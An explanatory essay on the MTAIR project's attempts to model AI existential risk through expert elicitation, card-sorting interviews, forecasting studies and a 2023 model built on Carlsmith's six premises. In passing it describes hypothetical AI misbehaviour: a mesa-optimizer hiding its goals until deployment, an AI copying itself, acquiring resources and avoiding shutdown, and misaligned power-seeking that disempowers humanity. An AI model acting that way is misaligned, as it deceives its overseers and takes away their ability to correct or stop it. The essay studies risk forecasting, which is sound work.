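The team expected some answers to change the model's structure. In its example, an expert estimates how fast hardware will improve, then adds that this depends on economic growth. The expert expects one range of rates if early AI speeds up the economy before HLMI arrives, and another if it doesn't. The team would get two distributions from this answer and would need to add an arrow from early AI's effect on the economy to hardware progress.

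That arrow causes no problem by itself, but the same expert may well think that better hardware also produces better early AI. The arrows would then form a loop, which the map did not allow. The team would have had to leave out part of the expert's answer or model each year separately.

Users could combine the experts' answers for the Monte Carlo simulation by choosing a subset of experts or a weighted average. But averaging the answers for each node can produce an overall risk that none of the experts would accept. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent things to go wrong. One expert gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives 10% and 90%, so each believes the risk is 9%. Averaging makes both probabilities 50% and the risk 25%. Running the model separately for each expert avoids this problem, and Analytica's lists of viewpoints would have made that fairly easy.

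### Recording confidence

One expert might say "30%" after long study, and another might say it as little more than a guess. The team had not fully decided how to represent the difference. By default it would use second-order probabilities, meaning a probability distribution over probability estimates. The first expert's distribution would be narrow, perhaps from 28% to 32%, while the second's might run from 0% to 60%.

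This extra information does not always affect the forecast. If both distributions are symmetrical around 30%, both experts give the same overall probability for a single yes-or-no event. The spread still shows how far a result could move if the expert learned more, and it can change the forecast when the same uncertain estimate affects several nodes. The 2023 model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, used a second-order distribution for the variation between experts.

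The team also listed several alternatives:

- **Imprecise probabilities** would let an expert give a range, such as 10% to 40%, without saying which values inside it are more likely.
- **Dempster–Shafer theory** lets an expert leave some weight uncommitted. Someone might assign 30% to "yes", 20% to "no" and 50% to "either", so that the support for "yes" lies between 30% and 80%.
- **Subjective logic** also records belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds a base rate for dividing up the uncertain part. With a base rate of 50%, the same answer becomes a probability of 55%.
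- **Causal networks** would represent an estimate through the causes that the expert thinks lie behind it.

These options would have required different questions. If an expert gave only a range, the team would need to interview them again to get a full distribution. For simplicity, and because the model was meant to help with decisions, the team expected to eventually convert the experts' confidence into distributions over probabilities.

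The team also planned to explicitly include doubts that do not belong to any one node, which it called meta-uncertainties. Its list covered the reliability of long-term forecasting, of expert elicitation in general and of the team's own elicitation; whether the model had the right structure; whether the team had chosen the right historical comparisons; possible cognitive biases; and "unknown unknowns".

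A reader who distrusted long-term forecasts could give less weight to the model's conclusions, but would then have to give more weight to something else, and the plan did not specify what. Depending on that alternative, doubt about the model can raise the estimated risk as easily as lower it. Suppose the model gives a 10% risk of catastrophe and the reader gives it half the weight. If the reader would otherwise have guessed 2%, the combined estimate is 6%. If the reader would have guessed 50%, it is 30%.

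### Numbers and software in the 2021 map

The posts about the map contain some numbers, but none came from asking outside experts the map's questions. The analogies module had a classifier for combining probabilities, but its post gave no values for them.

The module on routes to HLMI had actual figures, including an estimate of the yearly chance of HLMI based on other ambitious scientific projects. The team's sample list had two successes, nuclear energy and the internet, and one project still unfinished, a cure for cancer. Together they represented about 88 years of serious effort, so the success rate was 2.3% a year, or one success every 44 years. Because long failure suggests that a project is hard, the team then used this formula:

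P = 1 / (Y + m)

Y is the number of years people have tried without success. The team set m to 44 here to give an even chance of success within the average time for such projects. Counting from 1956, Y was 66 in 2022, so the chance of HLMI that year was 1/110, or about 0.9%. A similar calculation based on the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions gave 0.3%.

The team called the first example dubious, and people could reasonably disagree about which projects to include. Removing the cure for cancer more than doubles the success rate, to 5.3% a year, but raises the estimate for 2022 only to about 1.2%, because the 66 years without HLMI now far outweigh the starting rate. The same module estimated a 9% yearly chance that someone would develop a new method for reaching HLMI, because researchers had come up with about six methods in 65 years.

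The takeoff module had rough ranges for the number of remaining breakthroughs but no exact values. Martin and Eth still planned to create a distribution for the rate of economic growth after HLMI. A team member commented under *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* that the model assigned the claim about AI with slightly too little hardware a fixed likelihood for each type of HLMI, so the Analytica file contained at least some probabilities that the post did not give. The failure modes module had a cut-off of half of world GDP, which is an assumption about power rather than a probability.

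One reader urged the team to build an interactive website where people could open parts of the graph, read about each node and enter their own estimates. A team member replied that the Analytica version could already do all of this. It showed a description when a user pointed at a node, although the team had not written all the descriptions, and it had a dashboard for entering numbers and seeing the updated results. The team had not shown the dashboard in the posts because they were mostly about the first phase, and the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation.

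The map would have been hard for outsiders to use. Analytica's free version ran on Windows and could display the full model, but editing the model required an expensive licence. The team avoided the web version, which it found clunky and buggy, and hoped a coming update would fix this. A reader later searched the posts and the 2022 report for an interactive copy of the full graph, or even an image with legible text, and found neither.

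The second phase had a narrower aim and was under way by the time the Analytica website ran a case study citing the 2022 report. Englander was working with Max Henrion and Lonnie Chrisman, the software company's chief executive and chief technology officer, to quantify selected forecasts, risks and interventions.

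## The card-sorting interviews the team tested

David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were developing interviews to find out whether experts meant the same things by the map's terms. Some of this work had probably begun before the Long-Term Future Fund grant, since Manheim wrote in his application about continuing it.

The team described the pile sort in the most detail. In this type of interview, a person groups cards labeled with terms and explains the grouping. The team was also considering several other approaches but did not describe them.

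### Why definitions came before numbers

An expert's number is useful in a model only if the expert understands the question and interprets it the same way as the other experts and the modeller. A difference between the expert's and the modeller's interpretations is easy to overlook because it can look like agreement.

For example, the team's definition of HLMI includes machines that can collectively do nearly all human tasks, so a large set of specialised systems could qualify. Two experts asked when HLMI will arrive might both assume the question is about a single system that can do everything, and answer 2060. Had they understood the definition, they might have said 2045. The team would see that the two answers matched and become more confident in a date that is fifteen years off.

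Other experts dispute whether HLMI is a valid concept. One might leave the question blank. Another might answer "never", which the model would treat as a forecast of very slow progress, even if that expert expects AI systems that look nothing like human workers to transform the economy within a decade.

The team's other example was the question "will mesa-optimizers emerge", meaning whether training will produce algorithms that themselves search for ways to meet an objective. A conventional chess program does this kind of search when it examines possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best position. If developers train a neural network to copy the moves of strong players, the network might learn to look ahead like the chess program, or it might learn thousands of rules of thumb and never compare outcomes.

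Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a mesa-optimizer. Someone who includes any network that reliably steers towards a result may say that mesa-optimizers already exist, while someone who requires an explicit search may call them unlikely. Their answers would make them seem to disagree sharply, even if they expected exactly the same behaviour from future AI systems.

Unclear terms also affect who can answer. The team expected that people who weren't already worried about mesa-optimizers would mostly be unable to give a useful answer, which would bias the results. The bias could be large. In a hypothetical survey of 100 researchers, 20 already worry about mesa-optimizers and put their probability at 70% on average. The other 80 would say 20% if somebody explained the term, but only ten of them work it out and reply. The 30 replies average 53%, but all 100 researchers would have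 averaged 30%.

Plainer wording would let more people answer, but it can change the question. "Will training produce AI systems with goals of their own?" is easier to understand, yet a system might have something like a goal without carrying out any search. The team would first have to know whether goals or search mattered for the risk, and whether experts treated the two as the same.

Modellers in other fields also spend time on concepts before they ask for numbers. The Utrecht researchers needed more interviews to settle their network's variables and arrows than to get its probabilities, even though their cancer specialists already shared a medical vocabulary.

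### How an interview worked

The interviewer began with a board of movable cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety. A sample prompt asked the participant to group the cards "in a way that seems useful for understanding what the terms are". The participant could decide how many groups to make and what made two terms similar.

While moving the cards, participants could talk about their reasons and doubts, and write new cards for anything that seemed missing. Terms often fitted into more than one group, so the interviewers encouraged participants to duplicate cards.

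Along the way, the interviewer asked participants how they understood a term, why they had grouped certain cards together, how one group related to another, and whether other people would agree. The last question could be especially useful, since experts sometimes know that they use a word in an unusual way and will say so if asked.

In an invented example, one participant puts "mesa-optimizer" next to "deception" and explains that such a system might hide its goals until people deploy it. Another puts it next to "evolution", because evolution is a kind of search that produced humans, who search for ways to meet their own goals. The first person is using the term for a particular danger, while the second is using it for any case in which one search process creates another, dangerous or not. If both had only given a probability, the team could not have noticed that they meant different things.

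Each session produced notes on the main questions and uncertainties, along with the final arrangement of the board. The team published a picture of the board from a sample session. It planned to compare the results across experts to see whether and where their conceptual models conflicted. It could also use what it learned to interpret the experts' numbers later.

The team liked pile sorting because people could discuss the terms without having a structure forced on them. A questionnaire based on the map would have imposed a structure by separating takeoff from learned optimization, whether or not the expert saw them as separate subjects. But the choice of cards still shapes the discussion somewhat. A participant who sees "takeoff", "mesa-optimizer" and "deception" on the board has already seen how the AI safety community divides up the subject, and a blank card helps only if the participant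 thinks of the missing idea.

### Where pile sorting comes from

The team adapted the method from sociology and anthropology. Web designers use much the same technique to organise the pages of a site. They call it card sorting, while anthropologists call it pile sorting, according to MandE News, a website about monitoring and evaluation.

UXmatters' *Revisiting the Pile Sort Method of User Research* (2014) credits Michael Burton with introducing the pile sort to anthropology in 1975, as a way to collect data about "what goes with what". Burton gave 108 high-school students 58 American English terms for roles and asked them to group the terms they felt belonged together. Social scientists now often combine pile sorts with factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few dimensions underlying many answers.

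Another common approach starts by counting how often sorters put each pair of cards in the same group. The invented example below has three sorters and five cards.

| Sorter | Groups |
|---|---|
| Ana | HLMI, AGI, fast takeoff / mesa-optimizer, deception |
| Ben | HLMI, AGI / fast takeoff, mesa-optimizer, deception |
| Carla | HLMI, fast takeoff / AGI, mesa-optimizer / deception |

Ana and Ben both put HLMI with AGI (artificial general intelligence), and Carla didn't, so that pair gets a count of 2. The other pairs are counted the same way.

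| | AGI | Fast takeoff | Mesa-optimizer | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HLMI** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **AGI** | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fast takeoff** | | | 1 | 1 |
| **Mesa-optimizer** | | | | 2 |

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) can turn these counts into a flat map with a point for each card. Cards that people put together more often appear closer to each other. In this example, HLMI would be near AGI and fast takeoff, and mesa-optimizer would be near deception.

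A researcher can analyze five cards without a computer, but Burton's 58 terms make 1,653 pairs. The method also needs more than three people. *Presenting the results of a sorting task with MDS*, a guide to the technique, recommends at least five sorters and preferably more, and some instructions for anthropology students specify 25.

### Why the usual analysis fitted poorly

The team objected briefly that such methods were typically for clearer types of questions and simpler sorting. The example above suggests what can go wrong.

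Suppose Ana grouped AGI with fast takeoff because both concern the arrival of advanced AI, and Carla grouped AGI with mesa-optimizer because she thinks both terms are badly defined. Each pair gets a count of 1, so the two pairs appear equally similar in the picture. But Carla identified two terms that the team should clarify before asking her for probabilities, not a similarity between the technologies, and the count doesn't record her reason.

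Letting participants change the cards also causes problems. If Ana also copies "fast takeoff" into her second group, she contributes six pairs to the table instead of four, which gives her more influence on the picture. If Ben adds a card for "regulation", a zero in Ana's and Carla's columns would wrongly suggest that they saw no connection, when they never had a chance to group that card with anything.

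Even a perfect table of similarities would lack the arrows an influence diagram needs, because piles show only which concepts people group together. Ana and Ben both put mesa-optimizer with deception, but the interviewer would have to ask whether they meant that mesa-optimizers are likely to deceive people, that deception would be evidence of a mesa-optimizer, or only that researchers tend to discuss the two together.

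A more basic problem is that the team wanted something different from a pile sort than what it is usually used for. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, describes cultural domain analysis, which uses such methods in anthropology, as a study of how a group thinks about a topic. Combining the members' sorts makes sense if they mostly share the same categories. Peters, in *Qualitative Methods in Monitoring and Evaluation*, warns that the exercise may not be useful unless everyone understands the items they sort. The MTAIR team was handing out these cards partly because it suspected that people understood them differently. Averaging the sorts could easily produce a conceptual model that no expert held.

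The same UF/IFAS guide covers conceptual content cognitive mapping, which looks closer to what the team needed. Each participant arranges cards to show their own mental model, including how they organise the ideas. The researcher can analyse one person's model alone or several as a group. MTAIR's interviews were similar in that an expert could produce a coherent board that looked nothing like anyone else's, and the team would count this as a finding.

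Other variations might have helped with Carla's case. *Making Sense of Card Sorting* (Fincher, 2005) describes open sorts, in which participants name each group and the criterion behind it, and repeated sorts, in which they sort the same items again into different groups. Carla could have sorted the cards once by subject and once by how clear she found them. The team could then have made a separate table for each criterion, so her complaint about definitions would not have looked like a claim about AI.

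Fincher also concludes that researchers can meaningfully analyse even large sets of sorts if they combine interpretation with computation, so the team's problem looks difficult but not hopeless. Somebody would still have to read the explanations and judge, for example, whether "badly defined" and "too speculative" count as the same criterion, and two readers might disagree.

The team found no clear way to summarise or present the interviews except through extensive qualitative discussion, and called this a key unresolved challenge. Long discussions can be very informative for participants, but they are harder to use in a model, where each node needs a short definition that the next expert can read and answer.

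### The team's doubts and what came of the interviews

When the team described the pile sort in the last post of its series, it was still testing the method internally and had not yet used it with outside experts.

Internal tests can show whether people follow the prompt and whether the interviewer's questions get them to explain themselves, but they are a poor guide to how much outside experts would disagree. Members of the team had spent months reading the same literature and agreeing on definitions for the map, so they probably used many of the terms in similar ways. An interview with a machine learning researcher who had never read about mesa-optimizers would have been a much harder test.

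The team wrote that the interviews might be unlikely to provide a useful understanding of the field, and that the conceptual model might be more valuable than any numerical estimates. It called this a critical question and hoped to settle it through feedback from its own members, outside advisers, and decision makers among effective altruists and longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future. The team would go ahead with the interviews if the feedback was positive. It was also looking for collaborators and had contacted some.

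Such feedback could show whether anyone wanted the results, but to learn whether the method worked, the team needed a few outside experts to sort the cards. If five of them had explained "mesa-optimizer" in five different ways, the team would have known that it couldn't yet ask for a probability, whereas if all five had agreed, it could have asked with more confidence.

A reader who commented outside the Alignment Forum thought the work was worth doing despite the difficulties. They argued that AI risk depends more on expert testimony than many other fields do, even though it is still unclear who the experts are. They thought this made elicitation more urgent, because a map of what researchers believe would give people better grounds for discussion even if it settled nothing directly. A team member strongly agreed that doing elicitations well was particularly important. Another reader suggested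 looking at ModelCollab and CatColab, two collaborative modelling projects that might have helped with the separate problem of combining different people's models.

The team had also promised a paper reviewing where past elicitations had succeeded or failed, and the new interview methods were supposed to build on it. The team does not appear to have published the review or any results from the pile sorts. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, the team's 2022 summary report, mentions "engagement with experts" but does not describe what form it took.

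## Who was to count as an expert, and who was consulted

The team would have needed to choose experts to extend the card-sorting interviews beyond its own members. It had no single definition of an expert, because it thought that who counted as one depended on the question. For disputes about definitions, such as what counts as a mesa-optimizer, it expected the experts to come from the AI safety community and closely related fields. For other nodes, it suggested machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists.

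Experts are easier to find for the model's nodes than for the arrows between them. An evolutionary biologist could judge how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, and a machine learning researcher could judge whether current methods will keep improving with more computing power. But few people have much training in the links between fields, such as the arrow from the design of the brain's cortex to the ease of improving AI.

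The team also planned to ask several groups some of the same questions, to find out whether their views differed. It would have had to report each group's answers separately, because a combined average would depend on how many people from each group replied.

### Scarce time and uncertain forecasts

The experts the team most wanted were the hardest to get, because people at the front of a field have the least time to spare. The team didn't think more available researchers could simply replace them, because it saw a dramatic difference between those who lead a field and those who do what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", the routine work of solving problems within an accepted framework. It hoped its new interview methods would let it give suitable weight to the leading experts' view of how the questions fit together.

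To give the leading experts extra weight, the team would have needed some agreement on who they were, which is part of what people in this field dispute. Alignment researchers may regard a colleague as the leading thinker on mesa-optimizers, but a machine learning researcher who doubts that the concept makes sense has no reason to give that person extra weight.

Someone who supplies good concepts may still forecast badly, for example by being the first to describe a way that training goes wrong but greatly misjudging how often it will happen. The team saw good reasons to think that generalist forecasters, who make predictions on many subjects, would be better at estimating probabilities. It was interested in combining experts and forecasters, possibly by having experts propose the models and forecasters make predictions about them, but left the choice for a later stage.

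### The people who shaped the map

The team never assembled such a panel and published no recruitment target, invitation list or response rate for outside experts. The people who influenced the map became involved in other ways.

| Group | Who they were | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Team members | Seven people from APL and nine from outside it | Reviewed the literature, built the modules and wrote the posts |
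| Researchers consulted on the project | Ashley Llorens, I-Jeng Wang, Jim Scouras, Helen Toner, Rohin Shah, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Danny Hernandez and several who preferred not to be named | Feedback and discussion |
| Reviewers of the posts | Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda, Adam Shimi, Edo Arad and Ozzie Gooen | Feedback on the written series |
| Other groups interested in elicitation | Not named | Discussion of methods |
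| Forum readers | Anyone who chose to comment | Public objections and suggestions |

(The estimates in the 2023 model came from yet another group, the reviewers of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.)

People who know the AI safety literature are well placed to notice a missing argument or an unfair account of someone's position. Shah, for example, had co-written the 2019 diagram the project grew out of, so he could tell whether the team had understood the debates in it. For the same reason, his approval would be weak evidence that the map made sense to researchers who divide up the subject differently.

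No one named in the table is known mainly as an evolutionary biologist, although the map relies on evolution for some of its evidence about AI. Some of the unnamed reviewers may have had that expertise. The acknowledgements also don't record what each person read, what they objected to or what the team changed as a result, so readers can't tell from them how many reviewers accepted a particular arrow.

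The team called comments on its posts one of the most useful ways to get feedback on the model. It asked readers to point out views the map failed to capture, missing uncertainties that might be cruxes, and explanations that seemed confused. It also asked about nodes that seemed obvious or unimportant, since other readers might disagree. These are good questions to ask about a diagram's structure. A reader can answer one in a paragraph, and others can reply in public, which they can't do after a private interview.

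The lack of comments on learned optimization is hard to interpret, though. It might mean that people accepted every node, found the subject too difficult or never opened the page. In a survey, the organisers would at least know who had seen a question and left it blank.

Most people who read the Alignment Forum already think AI risk deserves their attention. A machine learning researcher who thinks the subject is misguided probably won't visit, so they won't explain in the comments which node they reject first. The comments could show that an objection existed, but not how common it was among researchers.

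### Putting domain experts and forecasters together

MTAIR never tried its idea of combining domain experts with generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together in April and May 2023 in an "adversarial collaboration," a project in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The two groups had disagreed strongly about AI in the institute's large forecasting tournament on existential risks the year before, and had hardly persuaded each other.

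*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 22 people for the follow-up. Eleven were "sceptics" who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, and two were domain experts. The other eleven were "concerned" domain experts whom the institute expected to put that chance above 10%. The institute began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

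The participants met in pairs, one from each side, for video calls every two weeks. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates of the long-term risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes, and asked for forecasts of about an hour on four.

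The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Some of the difference came from extra reading and expert sessions for the sceptics, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Even 31 hours is far more than most surveys get from a domain expert, so paying a small, selected group may partly solve the problem of experts having little time.

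The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The answers barely changed over eight weeks of discussion.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

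Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release, rather than to anything a sceptic had told them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more only corrected a typing error.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains much of the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader of the institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

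The method for testing cruxes resembles a very small influence diagram. Each participant gave a probability for the catastrophe, a probability for the crux, and a probability for the catastrophe if the crux came true. The organisers then calculated the remaining number:

P(catastrophe if not crux) = [P(catastrophe) − P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux)] / [1 − P(crux)]

In one of their illustrations, a participant starts with a forecast of 25%, gives the crux a 20% chance of coming true, and would lower the forecast to 6.2% if it did. The formula gives a forecast of 29.7% if it doesn't. Calculating the last number saves a question and guarantees that all four are consistent. MTAIR could have used this method for nodes with a single parent.

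One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The organisers did not ask how people would react to several cruxes coming true together, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gap a network of cruxes would explain.

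For another crux, the organisers asked participants how their estimates would change if alignment researchers became much less worried about AI. One concerned participant would have halved their estimate, from 30% to 15%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups largely distrusted each other's analyses and disagreed about whose opinions mattered. If MTAIR had given extra weight to leading alignment researchers, many sceptics would probably have rejected the result for that reason alone.

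Participants also disagreed about how rapid economic growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought the risk would rise if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, whether because of AI or something else. Eight thought it would fall, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Both camps were split, so MTAIR could not have used one set of numbers to represent everyone in a camp.

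It is also not obvious how to combine the final estimates. The ordinary average of the two medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. Forecasters use both, and here the choice between them changes the answer more than eight weeks of argument did.

The collaboration did not quite test MTAIR's idea, because both groups proposed questions and both made forecasts. The institute had also chosen people partly for their opinions, so one can't generalize from the gap to all forecasters and experts. Nobody will know for decades which side was closer to the truth.

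The earlier tournament offers some evidence about shorter-term accuracy. The institute scored 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. These results give little support to the idea that generalists should supply the numbers, at least for questions a few years ahead. Superforecasters' records come mostly from geopolitical questions settled within two years, so an advantage on questions about 2100 is even harder to establish.

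### Recruiting 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with a much larger panel. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and completed up to three rounds between September and November 2025. David Manheim is one of the study's many listed authors, a large share of whom served on the panel.

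The entry criteria were broad. A person needed either two years in a relevant job, such as a post at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Participants then said which of 24 risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. Like MTAIR's plan, this approach treats expertise as dependent on the question, but it relies on people to judge their own expertise. On average, participants said they knew about eight of the risks. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose workings people can't understand or explain.

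The organisers found participants through direct invitations, referrals from other participants, a public form and professional networks. They could calculate a response rate only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Across the whole panel, 79% finished all three rounds. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, which fits MTAIR's worry about access to people at the forefront of the field, though employers' rules may also have kept some away.

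Saeri and colleagues preferred domain experts to generalist forecasters because they thought comparing 24 technical risks required specialised knowledge. They acknowledged that their panel might be less well calibrated as a result, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The panel estimated that, without new measures against them, 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

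For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no extra measures, and once assuming they would take practical, affordable ones. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people or organisations and 14 industries were to the risk, and how responsible each of the seven kinds was for dealing with it. Everyone also chose up to three top concerns from the full list of risks.

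Despite written definitions, experts interpreted one of the 24 questions, on AI welfare, in different ways because the harm scale had no category for harm to AI systems themselves. The organisers left that risk out of their main charts. MTAIR had hoped to catch this sort of problem in its card-sorting interviews before asking anyone for a number.

Rating the risks took time, since each required about 36 judgments and someone who rated eight made nearly 300. But the risks were rated independently, so an expert on fraud could skip environmental harm without affecting anyone's results, and never had to estimate the chance of fraud in a world where AI companies were racing each other and regulation had failed. In a causal model, if an expert skips a node, somebody else has to supply the missing estimate, and that person may interpret the neighbouring nodes differently.

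The organisers chose not to divide the 24 risks further because the extra questions would have been too much for a three-round study. They also did not ask how the risks were connected. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85% if they are independent, but only 10% if they always occur together. To narrow that range, experts would have to estimate how much one catastrophe changes the chance of another. The 18 risks form 153 pairs, and questions about pairs would still miss any effect that appears only when three or more risks combine.

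## The 2023 model, which ran on estimates collected by others

In August 2023 the project published a working model that ran on expert estimates others had collected. Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander described it in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The model has about 150 objects, Analytica's word for nodes, modules and similar parts. Its main calculation multiplies six probabilities.

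### From the map to six sliders

The 2021 map used whole modules to estimate when HLMI might arrive, with nodes for budgets, computing prices and seven technical routes. In the 2023 model, a user answers that kind of question by moving one slider. No slider covers takeoff speed or mesa-optimizers, so users have to account for these themselves when they estimate the later steps. The remaining objects store other people's answers, add uncertainty to them, bring in some broader considerations and combine the results.

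This was a big reduction, but it made the model much easier to use. Anyone could run it in a web browser and see how their own estimates changed the result.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander hoped that a model would get people to argue about specific assumptions instead of calling each other names like "doomer" and "accelerationist". Their precedent was a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a model refocused that discussion, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved then agreed on one plan. Those organisations were taking part in the discussion, whereas most of the experts whose estimates went into the AI model had provided them for a different purpose, more than a year before the model came out.

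### Carlsmith's six premises

The six probabilities come from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report that Joe Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy. The report is about what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capabilities means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that the models of the world they use to plan accurately represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

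Carlsmith worries that such systems might seek power in ways nobody intended because of problems with their objectives. He called this misaligned power-seeking and split the path from it to catastrophe into six premises. All six concern the period up to 2070, and each estimate assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
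| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in misaligned ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
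| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate that AI will disempower humanity is 5.4%. The 40% figure for disempowerment is much higher because it applies only to worlds in which misaligned systems have already done about a trillion dollars of damage.

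The incentives premise can hold even if nobody wants a planning, power-aware system for its own sake. In Carlsmith's analogy, if people will buy tables and you can only make flammable ones, you have an incentive to make those, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones.

Carlsmith called his probabilities highly unstable. His low estimate for the whole argument was about 0.1% and his high estimate was about 40%. He would also have raised the 5% somewhat to allow for disasters that don't fit all six premises. About a year later, he put the risk above 10%.

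*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lists seven conditions for catastrophe because it splits the premise on high-impact failures into two conditions, that people deploy misaligned systems and that those systems can cause a global disaster. The model still takes six inputs. Users can choose a date other than 2070, as long as they use the same date for every question.

### The reviewers and their answers

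Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, had asked people to review a draft of his report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of these reviews and a table of the reviewers' probabilities and main objections. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. The article on the model calls the reviewers AI safety researchers, which is too narrow because several are academic philosophers. One forum reader was surprised to find no mainstream machine learning researchers among them.

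Each reviewer filled in a form with twenty questions. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is a completed example. The form asked for "rough subjective probabilities" and explained them through bets. For example, you think an event is less than 10% likely if you would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die comes up 1 than when the event happens.

The article on the model wrongly dates the reviews to August 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner dated his form 10 August 2021 and described his views as those of about July that year. Carlsmith published most of the reviews in December 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, then added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023.

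The table shows the answers as percentages. The second-to-last column shows the product of each person's six answers, and the last shows the overall risk the reviewer stated.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
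| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
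| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | – | under 0.001 |

The reviewers' answers were not independent of Carlsmith's, because they were responding to a report that contained his numbers. Aschenbrenner copied three of the six, writing that 80% for incentives "seems right to me" and that he would accept 40% for alignment difficulty and 65% for high-impact failures. The reviewers' answers might have varied even more if they had given them before seeing Carlsmith's.

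Several people filled in the form despite being uncomfortable with its categories. Ben Garfinkel wrote in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he found it hard to give a probability for the central claim, partly because he wasn't sure which outcomes counted as disempowerment. The table presents his 30% estimate no differently from the others.

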